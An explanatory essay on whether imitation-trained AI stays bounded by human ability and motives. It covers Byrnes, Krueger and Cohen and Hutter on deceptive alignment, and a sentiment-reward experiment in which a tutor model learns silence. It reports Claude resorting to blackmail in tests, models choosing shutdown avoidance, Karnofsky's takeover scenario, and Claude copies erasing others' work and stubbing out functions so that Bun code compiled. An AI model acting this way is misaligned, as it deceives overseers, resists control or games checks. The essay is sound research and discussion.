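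Another participant thought Byrnes overrated the difficulty, because a language model could write out AlphaZero's search as text. A Go board with its estimated values takes a few hundred tokens, the small units of text that a model reads, so a context of 200,000 tokens has room to examine the 14 best moves and the 14 best replies to each. The model could then update its weights to match the improved estimates. Byrnes did not dispute that this might work, but it relies on changing the weights, which he had said a learning system would need to do.

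Byrnes developed the objection in a later post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). In the comments, he argued that a predictor can do only as well as the hypotheses available to it, and that a correct model of a person who learns for months falls far outside those hypotheses, however long the context. If engineers add a procedure that keeps training the model, the learning comes from that procedure and not from imitation. Wyeth answered that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too, and in the same way. He saw no reason in principle why training could not give a model this learning process, though he agreed that present methods don't.

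No experiment has settled the matter. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers still mostly treat continual learning as a problem of managing a model's context. But companies expect progress. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

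### Which humans, and for how long?

How much of the capability claim holds depends on which humans the system is compared with. A system that copies one clerk can do at most roughly what the clerk does on her best day, though it can do so every day. For a system that copies many people, pooling their knowledge and averaging out most of their mistakes raises the limit to what a well-run committee of everyone in the data could do. The claim can still be true when the comparison is with this committee, but it rules out little if the data comes from nearly everyone who has published anything. Such a committee includes virologists and people who write computer viruses, so it could cause several of the harms that an inability argument has to exclude.

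If Yudkowsky's argument is right, even the combined ability of the people a model imitates is not a guaranteed limit on what it can do. The argument is no reason to think that any particular model has passed that level, but developers cannot infer a limit from the training method and have to measure ability directly. Testing a model's ordinary output would measure only the ability of the character it is playing at the time.

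Byrnes's objection makes the length of the period T important. A copy that cannot keep learning might match its demonstrators for an afternoon but fall far behind them on a ten-year research programme, so the capability claim would be most likely to hold for the long projects that worry people most. This protection lasts only as long as the system remains a pure imitator. Byrnes gives the example of a program that first copies Pac-Man players who are kind to the ghosts, then keeps learning with its score as the reward, and would soon stop being kind to them. A developer who adds continual learning to make up for what imitation leaves out may lose both the limit on ability and the copied motives.

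## Does copying what people do also copy what they want?

Rewards can remove motives that a system copied from its demonstrator, as in Byrnes's Pac-Man example, but a system may also never acquire those motives. The alignment-by-imitation argument assumes that the system has them. Training compares the system with the demonstrator only on what they do, so this assumption is an inference from behavior.

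### Different goals behind the same actions

Suppose a hotel trains an imitator on 10,000 recorded conversations between a receptionist and her guests. She may want guests to get fair treatment or to leave good ratings. Either goal would lead her to find a quieter room for someone who can't sleep. But the two goals would lead her to act differently if a guest has paid twice for breakfast without noticing and telling him would spoil his mood.

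Only conversations like the one at breakfast are evidence of which goal she has. Suppose the record has ten of these among its 10,000 conversations, and she told the guest every time. If the first goal makes telling him 95% likely and the second makes it 50% likely, the odds in favour of the first rise by a factor of (0.95/0.5)¹⁰, or about 613.

There are no examples of how people act in a position that nobody has held, such as control over humanity, so what the imitator would do there depends on which explanation of people's behaviour the learner favoured before it saw any evidence. It also depends on the learner's errors. Christiano points out in *Against mimicry* that when a system can't match its target exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates the target.

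### Krueger's stronger planner

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2019) argued that the learner might learn a planner that is not human at all. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible learner biased toward simple explanations should find something like the planning process behind them. It probably won't find exactly the right process, though, and the one it finds may have the wrong goal. A planner with the wrong goal is likely to have reasons to gather resources and resist interference, since both help with most goals.

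Krueger's example is a person who plans over a limited period, or wants only a limited amount of something, and a learner that misses the limit. Take a shopkeeper who plans one season ahead and stops caring about profit once it covers her mortgage. If her season has H weeks and she needs c a week, she maximises

Σ min(profit in week t, c), for t = 1 to H

A program without H and c is shorter and might order the same stock on most days. But it would always rank more profit higher, and it would factor in any threat to profit decades from now.

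Krueger had "a significant amount of uncertainty" about how much this mattered. He acknowledged that mistakes in imitating a person might be fairly harmless, and that developers might restrict the learner to models that can't plan.

In the discussion of *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, one commenter proposed a test of good imitation. Developers would train a second program, a discriminator, to tell the system's actions from the person's. If the person could seize the AI laboratory by force but never would, even a simple discriminator should detect that a violent seizure was out of character. It would need access to the system's internal workings to detect subtler plans. Krueger answered that he did not expect developers to have such an ideal discriminator in time, and was worried about the systems people might actually build in the coming decades.

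Cohen first took Krueger's worry to be about a planner of roughly human ability with a slightly inhuman goal, which he didn't think would cause a catastrophe. Krueger explained that he meant superhuman planning, because a planner without human limits is probably simpler to describe. Cohen then pointed out that a Bayesian predictor would drop such hypotheses at once because they don't fit the training data. For any goal g, the hypothesis that the person is a superhuman planner pursuing g predicts that she will do something drastic, such as taking over the world, and she doesn't. If that hypothesis assigns her ordinary working day a probability of one in a million, and the hypothesis of human-like planning assigns it one in ten, a single day shifts the odds by a factor of 100,000 toward human-like planning.

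Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure it was decisive, because a neural network, unlike a Bayesian predictor, does not start with every hypothesis and discard the bad ones. He pictured its learning as a series of "aha" moments, mixed with memorising whatever its current explanation doesn't fit. The network might discover planning before it discovers the human limits on planning, and in between it would plan without those limits.

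Cohen and Hutter return to Krueger's argument in their *AI Magazine* article, asking why a system smart enough to take over the world would be unable to tell human planning from optimal planning. If a slightly different explanation fits the data better, an advanced learner will probably find it. They also consider a learner that plans optimally in a few special contexts, because it has seen optimal actions there, and plans like a person everywhere else. They think this would be a "curiously cumbersome" model of all the data.

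The danger in Krueger's window also depends on what the half-trained network can affect. In ordinary imitation training, its predictions go only to the training algorithm, so an unlimited planner that exists briefly in the middle of training has no direct way to act on the outside world. It becomes dangerous if developers release the network too early, or if the planner can somehow keep training from correcting it.

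### A hidden agent that plays along

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a way in which a planner might protect itself from training, which they called deceptive alignment. Their examples concerned reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for an imitator as follows:

1. Training produces a network that contains a sub-agent, a part with its own goal that controls what the network outputs.
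2. The sub-agent believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that training will alter it if its outputs differ from what the human did, and that its outputs will affect the world after release.
3. During training it therefore imitates well, so that training leaves its goal alone.
4. After release, it uses its outputs to gain control and pursue that goal.

Such a network would match the demonstrator perfectly throughout training. Testing it on more examples of the same kind would not help, because it would match those too. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that this might happen.

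Cohen and Hutter first reply that nothing in training would produce the beliefs in step 2. The sub-agent exists only because it helps the network predict, and for that it has to know how its choices affect the computation up to the point where the network outputs a prediction. It never sees a prediction change anything outside the network. It may know a great deal about Earth, since it has to predict people who live there, but modeling its own choices as affecting Earth would take extra machinery that doesn't make any prediction more accurate. The sub-agent also doesn't need to think of itself as existing beyond the next training step.

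The second reply is that training would gradually remove the sub-agent. Some part of the network, the sub-imitator, has to work out what the human would do. During training, the sub-agent only has to approve the sub-imitator's answers, and Cohen and Hutter write that "a rock could do that". The training algorithm could replace the sub-agent with a fixed yes, or reuse its parameters to catch exceptions that the sub-imitator misses. The sub-agent can't prevent this, because it can only approve or refuse each answer. Refusing brings a correction, and approving gives it no control over how training adjusts thousands or millions of parameters.

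The sub-agent might share its parameters with the sub-imitator, which would make the sub-agent harder to remove. Cohen and Hutter expect its unused skill at deciding whether to imitate to fade even so. They compare it to a network trained to name both the subject of a picture and the artist on a sound recording. If training continues on pictures alone, the network gets worse at naming artists, because the shared parameters adapt to the picture task.

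They do not consider the second reply conclusive, since it depends on the network's architecture. Networks that reuse the same parameters in several places complicate it, and nobody knows what future systems will look like. They put more trust in arguments that don't depend on architecture. The second reply also doesn't specify how quickly the sub-agent would fade, and if it fades slowly, it might last until release.

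Their first reply looks weaker for a model that learns from the internet than for a copy of one receptionist. Internet text describes how developers train and release language models, and it includes many stories about AIs that behave well until nobody can stop them. A network that predicts this text has to represent the facts in step 2. Cohen and Hutter can still say that knowing how language models work is different from using that knowledge to choose outputs. Their first reply fails more clearly once developers add reinforcement learning in which the model uses tools and sees the results, because the model's outputs then have visible effects. Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to such systems. They hold that capable agents that plan over the long term could plausibly cause human extinction, and they want regulators to treat these agents differently from imitators.

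### Planning in order to imitate

Christiano drew a distinction that helps to sort these arguments, between optimisation that results from imitation and optimisation that produces it. A system that copies an accountant looks for the lowest legal tax bill because accountants do. If all its planning is of this kind, its goals are probably the accountant's, or close to them. An undercover detective might do the same tax return just as well, because doing it well protects his cover. If the system's planning is like the detective's, we can infer almost nothing about its goals from the tax return.

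Yudkowsky has defended worries of both kinds. In 2008 he argued that very good prediction requires deciding what to pay attention to, and that whatever makes those decisions has accuracy as its goal. It might then seek control over humanity to get more resources for predicting. This worry is about optimisation that produces the imitation. Cohen and Hutter answer it much as they answer deceptive alignment, by arguing that the part that directs attention has seen its choices affect only a computation.

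In 2023 he argued that a system able to simulate people reasoning about means and ends must itself be able to reason that way, so imitation results in optimisation. Cohen and Hutter agree that the ability exists but deny that it is dangerous by itself. If a model imitates a manager who plans to buy computers, some part of it works out which emails she would send, but doing so doesn't send them. That part has computed a plan for her goal, using her methods, and no one has shown that the network would carry out any other plan.

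Christiano thought the language models he knew worked mainly like the accountant. It was much easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by giving them a text that nobody could predict without the solution. He expected real systems to do some of both, and doubted that anyone could work out by reasoning alone when the balance would shift. He took each stronger model that still worked like the accountant as weak evidence that the shift would come later than people had thought.

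Another participant in that discussion gave a reason to expect the shift. A human brain is very complicated to describe, so a learner that prefers short descriptions will penalise the honest hypothesis, "this is what that brain does". A cleverer reasoner could work out much of what brains are like from the pressures that shaped them, so the learner might prefer a short program for such a reasoner, with goals of its own, to the honest hypothesis. The participant couldn't name a milestone at which this would happen. Someone else objected that a short program can take a very long time to run, and that a network has to produce its answer in a limited number of steps. The two did not agree on how much training penalises slowness compared with complexity.

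Christiano's observation is about optimisation that a model learns from prediction. Developers of today's leading models also deliberately train them to optimise, by rewarding success, so whether goal-seeking might arise by accident matters less for these models.

### Reinforcement learning close to an imitator

Developers subtract the penalty that keeps a rewarded model close to its base policy from the reward. In symbols, they look for the policy π that maximises

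E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ base)

where r(y) is the reward for output y, E is the average over the outputs that π produces, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains that this form covers both rewards based on people's preferences and rewards for answers that pass a check, although practical algorithms only approximate it. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each output by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

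Suppose the demonstrator is a pension adviser who never lies to clients. When a client asks a type of question that isn't in her records, the base policy can't predict her answer with certainty and gives a comforting lie a probability of 0.1%. The lie earns a reward of 1 because clients like it, and the honest answer earns 0. With β at 0.5, the rewarded model lies 0.7% of the time. With β at 0.1, it lies 96% of the time. If the base policy had given the lie zero probability, the rewarded model would never tell it, whatever the reward.

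Keeping a model close to an imitation of a person does not guarantee that it stays close to the person. The base policy in this example imitates the adviser very well, with a divergence from her of only 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) in the direction that imitation training minimises. The rewarded model at β = 0.1 is about 6.4 nats from the base policy, but its divergence from the adviser is infinite because it often does something she never does.

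Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about this problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025). They study an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives more weight to shorter programs. They show that once something unprecedented happens, there is a policy that from then on earns nearly the highest possible reward, by the imitator's own predictions, while its total divergence from the imitator stays under a fixed limit. The limit is small if the reward rule, the new event, and a number the policy needs to find its plan are all simple to describe. It does not depend on how long the system runs or how well the demonstrators behaved.

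For every model of the demonstrator, the proof constructs a second model that makes the same predictions until the new event occurs, and then predicts that the demonstrator will do whatever earns the most reward. No evidence from before the event can distinguish the two. The second model starts with less weight only because its program is longer. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, its starting weight is about a billionth of the first model's.

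Cohen's reply to Krueger does not eliminate such rivals, because the data rule out only planners that would have acted differently in the data. The objection that they are cumbersome limits their weight but does not make it zero. A weight of one in a billion is reassuring for a pure imitator, which samples from its predictions and so would follow the rival about once in a billion such events. A system that seeks reward can follow it every time. It incurs the penalty of about 30 bits only once, when it switches, so the average penalty over a million later actions is almost nothing.

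More demonstrations help very little, because the limit rises only when the simplest events that have not yet happened become harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly, and they compare it with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

The theorem is narrower than the worry behind it. It concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can run, and it shows that a bad policy exists within the limit, not that training will find it. Whether a policy that earns nearly maximal reward is bad also depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues have in mind a system that could get the most reward by tampering with it.

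### The silent teacher

To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base policy was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only by prediction, which also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a small program scored how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The teacher had a fixed divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, rather than an adjustable penalty. They ran four experiments with the smaller budget and three with the larger, and discarded one of the four because that teacher had barely learned to earn reward.

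With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5, which was a reliable reward. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. It used most of the 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, the base policy predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher tried the same thing with moderate success.

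With a budget of 10 nats, training can make a pattern routine even if the base policy would produce it only about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps silent while the student says things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the base policy produces this pattern more often than people do, and training for reward exploited that error.

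When GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

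The experiment tested only one model with one crude reward, and the result was bad teaching, which is far from catastrophic. It also left a step of the theory untested. In the theorem, the bad policy is simple because it consists of maximising a simple reward, whereas staying silent is a simple policy whatever the reward. Still, the experiment shows a system departing from human behaviour while staying within a strict limit on divergence from an imitator.

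Other measures of distance do worse. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. Cohen and colleagues show that if developers limit this distance, reward training raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the base policy copies the demonstrator perfectly.

Their remedy is to replace the base policy with the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, as long as the true model is among those still counted as plausible. They prove that, under this condition, any policy within a given divergence of the cautious imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrator. In the pension example, the plausible models include the true one, under which the adviser never tells that lie. The cautious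 imitator therefore gives the lie zero probability, and no reward can raise that probability.

The restriction sometimes leaves the system with no permitted action, so it has to ask a person. Cohen and colleagues also expect the restriction to hold back the most capable systems. They aim for performance that is "decently superhuman" and avoids catastrophe. An ensemble of networks might stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the networks might all leave out the same possibility.

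### Motives learned from stories about AI

People write about motives they do not have. A novelist can invent a computer that murders its crew without wanting to murder anyone, and a model that learns to predict human writing also learns to predict what that computer would say and do. If a user tells the model that it is an AI, the model may treat the fictional computer as the most relevant example to follow.

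In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on that text with most documents about AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, one of which served goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Only some of the questions covered the same situations as the synthetic documents.

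| What the base model learned from | Bad choices, situations in the synthetic documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Pretraining caused these differences, since the models had received no other training. The good examples also affected behaviour in new situations, but the extra bad examples did not. Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same post-training, first on examples of good conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. The version with extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary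 one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has learned it clearly.

Choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out a plan, so the percentages don't measure how often such a model would resist shutdown. They do show a base model breaking the motivational bound without any hidden planner. This happens because the model faithfully imitates human writing, which includes characters whose aims few of its authors share. A model trained to imitate one accountant from her work records would have much less of this material to draw on.

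Later training can bring out such a character by accident. In emergent misalignment, developers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with security flaws, and the model then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. A possible explanation is that, as with the receptionist, the training examples don't distinguish between two hypotheses, that the model should write bad code and that it should act as a malicious person would.

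In this case fine-tuning causes the change, but pretraining seems to influence where it shows up. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of pre-trained models as they read test questions. From this activity alone, they could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning. That finding is a correlation, but *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the pretraining data directly, in a small artificial world where each task had a normal and a misaligned version. For a hard task, misalignment spread from one domain to others more readily if pretraining had included the misaligned version. The study notes that repeating this with natural language would require training large models from scratch, which would be prohibitively expensive.

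Emergent misalignment is also less common than early reports might suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. But larger models were more prone to it (the correlation with size was 0.67), so the problem may be more common in future models if they are larger.

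In tests, one of Anthropic's finished models, Claude, resorted to blackmail in a situation that The Next Web (2026) likened to the standard premise of stories about AIs facing shutdown. Anthropic attributed this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believed that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. This is a developer's account of its own product, and it is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment like that of Tice and colleagues.

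Anthropic reported that training Claude on demonstrations of good behaviour "wasn't enough" to fix the bad behaviour, and that teaching the model why that behaviour was wrong worked better. It has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but its researchers still found behaviour that concerned them in a broader range of simulated deployments where a failure could do harm.

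## What does running faster do to the limit on ability?

Suppose training succeeds fully and produces an imitation learner that matches one competent engineer in both ability and motive. The developer will probably want to run it faster and in many copies, since that is much cheaper than training something better. As with the turbine engineer, the limit on ability still holds for each step at any speed, but it may not hold for the outcomes.

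### Thinking faster

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter on them, a speed superintelligence can do what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, even with plenty of time.

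An imitator becomes a speed superintelligence if developers run it fast enough, and a collective one if they run enough copies. Neither requires a thought that no person could have had. Bostrom saw a great deal of room for speed, because electronic components can work about ten million times faster than neurons. (A program may need many operations to do the work of one neuron, so this is not an estimate of how fast it would think.)

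Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes the idea to an extreme. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and people eventually work out that the flickers are pictures from another universe, which runs ours as a simulation. Physicists have ten years to study each picture before the next arrives, and they infer much of the other universe's physics from the first three. Much later, people persuade the aliens to connect them to the alien internet. They read the aliens' physics papers, trick someone into mixing chemicals that arrive by post, and so build tiny machines in the aliens' world. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity, a ratio of about 60 billion to one.

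Besides their speed, the people in the story have the advantage of an average IQ of 140, and the aliens are rather dim. Yudkowsky mainly argued that observations contain far more information than people extract from them. If he is right, the slow arrival of new data would limit a fast mind less, because the mind could spend years thinking about each observation.

### Waiting for the world

Even the people in the story had to wait for the aliens' laboratories. Most real projects also include work that faster thinking doesn't shorten, such as growing cells, shipping parts or waiting for someone to answer a letter. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and s the factor by which the thinking speeds up. If the project originally took one unit of time, it now takes (1 − f) for the waiting and f/s for the thinking, so

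overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The overall speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − f), however fast the thinking becomes.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The turbine engineer's copy, running at 100 times her speed, finished 80 years of work in just under ten months because the tests also ran 100 times faster. If the tests can't be sped up, the same work takes the copy almost nine years when tests take up a tenth of the engineer's time, and about 40 years when they take up half.

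In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI developer Dario Amodei describes a future AI system that would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but says the response time of the physical world or of the software it uses might limit it.

The limits in the table are less firm than they look, because f describes how people do the work. People use tests partly to save themselves thinking, which is slow for them. Suppose the engineer spends 90% of her time thinking and the rest on tests, and could halve the number of tests by thinking four times as much. Her project would then take 3.65 times as long. For a copy at 100 times her speed, the thinking would take 0.036 of the original project time and the tests 0.05, so the project would go 11.6 times faster, which is above the supposed limit of 10. A fast copy might also replace some tests with simulations, or run several tests at once.

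Waiting therefore reduces the effect of running faster but does not restore the original limit on ability. If the overall speed-up on a project is g, the copy can achieve in time T roughly what its demonstrator could achieve in time gT. The original claim about capability holds only if g stays close to 1 on every project that matters.

### Billions of copies

Copies help less than speed when the steps have to come in order. The reading group's author gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once are only a little quicker than one. In a larger project, suppose thinking takes 90% of the time and only half of that thinking can be divided among people. A single copy at 100 times human speed would then finish about nine times as fast as one person at ordinary speed, compared with 1.8 times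 as fast for a thousand copies at ordinary speed.

A very large number of human-level copies can still be decisive. Holden Karnofsky argued this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), using an earlier report's estimates of the computing power needed to train and run a human-level system. He calculated that if someone built the first such system around 2036, the computing power that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Amodei expects the computers that train a system to be able to run millions of instances of it. A million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as 100 million people, which is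 close to Karnofsky's range.

Karnofsky assumes that the copies want to overthrow humanity and that they coordinate, so his argument is only about P(able), whether they could succeed. He grants that people could try to switch off the servers, and that this would make a takeover harder. But he thinks a large enough population would find a way round it, for example by using money or deception to get human allies to rent property where the copies could run safely. He compares the copies to a planet of skilled people who attack our civilisation using only the internet. The scenarios are speculative, as he says, and they depend heavily on the copies acting together. None of them requires an individual copy to be cleverer than a talented person.

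The 2025 forum post *The IABIED statement is not literally true* uses the same arithmetic to defend optimism. Its author, a European AI Office employee writing in a personal capacity, disputes the central claim of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is that everyone will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques. The counterexample begins with some clever and benevolent friends, none of whom could take over the world or even get past a major company's security. But billions of emulations of them running at 100 times human speed would probably soon surpass humanity in economic, scientific and military ability, and so would billions of copies of an AI with similar talents. Such a collective would be a superintelligence by the book's own definition. The author thinks it would not kill everyone, because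 of its motives and its precautions against value drift.

A billion copies running at 100 times human speed would do 100 billion subjective years of thinking in one calendar year, or about 12 for every person alive. The author expects this to produce centuries of scientific and technological progress within years. That is a strong claim, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for experiments to finish. Fitting 200 years of progress into ten requires an overall speed-up of 20, which the copies would reach only if thinking made up at least 96% of the work. Building many laboratories and running experiments in parallel would lower that threshold, but the laboratories also take time to build.

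The example poses a problem for anyone who tests AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the period before AI could take over, when developers can still learn from mistakes, from the period after. In the example, a developer moves from the first period to the second without changing the model, so a test of one copy at ordinary speed would give the same result the day before and the day after.

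### Better thoughts or more of them

Some problems seem to need a better idea, which no amount of ordinary thinking would produce. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky writes that evolution used a trillion bird-years to "discover" flight, while people took hundreds of person-years. He concludes that speed is what distinguishes intelligence. But his comparison also supports this objection. A bird that thought a thousand times faster would still not design an aeroplane, because people succeeded by using a different method, which included mathematics and written records.

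Human civilisation has solved many problems that no one could solve in a lifetime, because each generation can build on the last one's work. A fast copy of a person could do the same if it can learn. If Byrnes is right that imitation does not copy how a person learns, a thousand subjective years would add much less to its ability.

Many copies would also have trouble working together. One participant in the reading group estimated that the number of scientists grew between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold from 1800 to 2000, while the total number of significant advances barely changed. He blamed organisation, because scientists can't read most of what others publish, so good work goes unnoticed. Others thought earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, recalled that his first publishable experiment was simple and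 each later one was much harder. He also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. The estimate relies on lists of significant advances, and the people who compile them may choose a similar number for each period regardless of what scientists achieve.

The objections apply much more strongly to adding copies than to running faster, though it matters which explanation is right. If the trouble is that scientists can't keep up with one another, a billion extra copies at ordinary speed would make it worse, but running an existing community of 10,000 scientists 100 times faster would not, because they would also read, referee and argue 100 times faster. If the easy discoveries are running out, a fast community would reach the hard ones sooner and then slow down. It would still be far ahead of the same community at ordinary speed, except where it had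 to wait for experiments.

The IABIED post accepts that numbers may not help with everything, such as a system's examination of its own goals. Bostrom answers that such a limit may be temporary. He distinguishes what a superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building something better. A fast collective that can't have a certain kind of thought might still do enough AI research to build a system that can. That system need not be an imitator, so neither claim in "human-bounded" would carry over to it.

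### Giving an imitator more computation

Nobody can yet run a faithful copy of a person at 100 times human speed, but researchers can give an imitator more computation for each decision. The simplest way is repeated sampling, in which the system produces many answers and a test selects the best. Suppose a copied programmer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fixing a difficult bug on each attempt, and the test detects any working fix. A thousand independent attempts give a 63% chance of success, and 5,000 give more than 99%. The programmer could have written the working fix herself, but she wouldn't have had time to make 5,000 attempts.

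Sampling n answers and keeping one can make any answer at most n times as likely, so if the imitation is exact, an answer that the imitated person would never give remains impossible. The results also depend heavily on the test used to choose the answer. Suppose that out of every 1,000 attempts at fixing a bug, 1 fixes it and passes the test, and 2 pass without fixing it. Two thirds of the answers that pass will then be wrong, no matter how many attempts the system makes.

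A more elaborate method is search, in which a program looks ahead before it chooses. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added search to chess models called Maia. Each model had learned to imitate Lichess players in a narrow band of ratings from about 10 million games. Before each move, the program explored 50 lines of play. At each position along a line, it followed the move a with the highest value of

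Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1)

where Q(a) is the estimated result of the move, τ(a) is the probability that a human would play it, N is the number of times the program has already explored a move from that position, and n(a) is how many of those times it chose this one. The number c sets how strongly human habits count. With a large c the program plays like the imitator, and with a small c it plays whatever seems most likely to win. The estimates of results came from human games too, so search gave the program no new information about chess.

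The model of players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of their moves without search and 54.3% with search and c set to 2. In 1,000-game matches, some versions with search won more than 90% of games against the model without search and still predicted human moves better. A 90% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 380 rating points. When c fell to 0.5, accuracy dropped to 52.4%, below the accuracy without search, so the program had begun to diverge from human play. Jacob and colleagues found a similar pattern in Go, with a model that had learned from about 73,000 professional games.

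The result is less dramatic than a 90% win rate suggests, because the plain imitator was hundreds of points weaker than the players it copied. Good players look ahead, which a network that picks a move immediately does not do, so search probably restored some of the ability that imitation had missed. Search improved predictions of stronger players' moves the most, which fits this explanation. Jacob and colleagues did not test their programs against people. They showed that extra computation can make an imitator much stronger while its moves remain human-like, but not that it can make the imitator better than the best humans.

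They also tried a version of Diplomacy without conversation. In Diplomacy, seven players form shifting alliances and all move at once. The search subtracted a penalty for diverging from human play, much like the penalty used in reinforcement learning. With one setting, the program predicted human orders as well as the plain imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker penalty, it outscored search without any penalty by about 5% and also predicted people better. Staying close to human play can therefore make a system more able, perhaps because success in Diplomacy depends on anticipating the other players.

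### A million lines in 11 days

A recent software project illustrates what many copies of a model can already do. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had copies of Anthropic's Claude translate Bun, a tool he created for running and testing JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Bun has over 22 million downloads a month. For much of the work, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. That model is not a pure imitator, so the project shows the scale of acceleration but provides little evidence about what imitation alone could do.

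Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the copies translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with about 64 running at once at the peak. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or about 33 times as long. Most of the speedup came from running many copies at once. If 64 copies had run the whole time, they would have worked for nearly two copy-years, compared with three engineer-years. Each copy would then have done only about one and a half times as much per calendar day as an engineer, and the copies didn't stop for nights or weekends.

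The port is more like checking invoices than improving a turbine, because Sumner could divide the 1,448 files among the copies. A company with several hundred spare engineers might conceivably have met the same deadline. The per-outcome bound therefore fails if H is Sumner's own team, but it may still hold if H is the whole software industry.

The delays fit the bottleneck formula. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies wrote the first draft in about two days. If they had written it instantly, the project would still have taken nine days, making it only 1.2 times faster. Most of the remaining time went to fixing about 16,000 compilation errors and then test failures across six types of computer. Some tests took more than a minute each, and one slow search command could freeze the machine's disk for minutes.

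The copies also got in one another's way. About two minutes into the main run, some of them used commands that set aside or erased changes the others had not yet saved, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. Later he asked them to make the code compile, and they did so partly by replacing faulty functions with empty ones. He fixed this by changing the instructions for the copies that reviewed the work. One engineer solved these coordination problems in hours.

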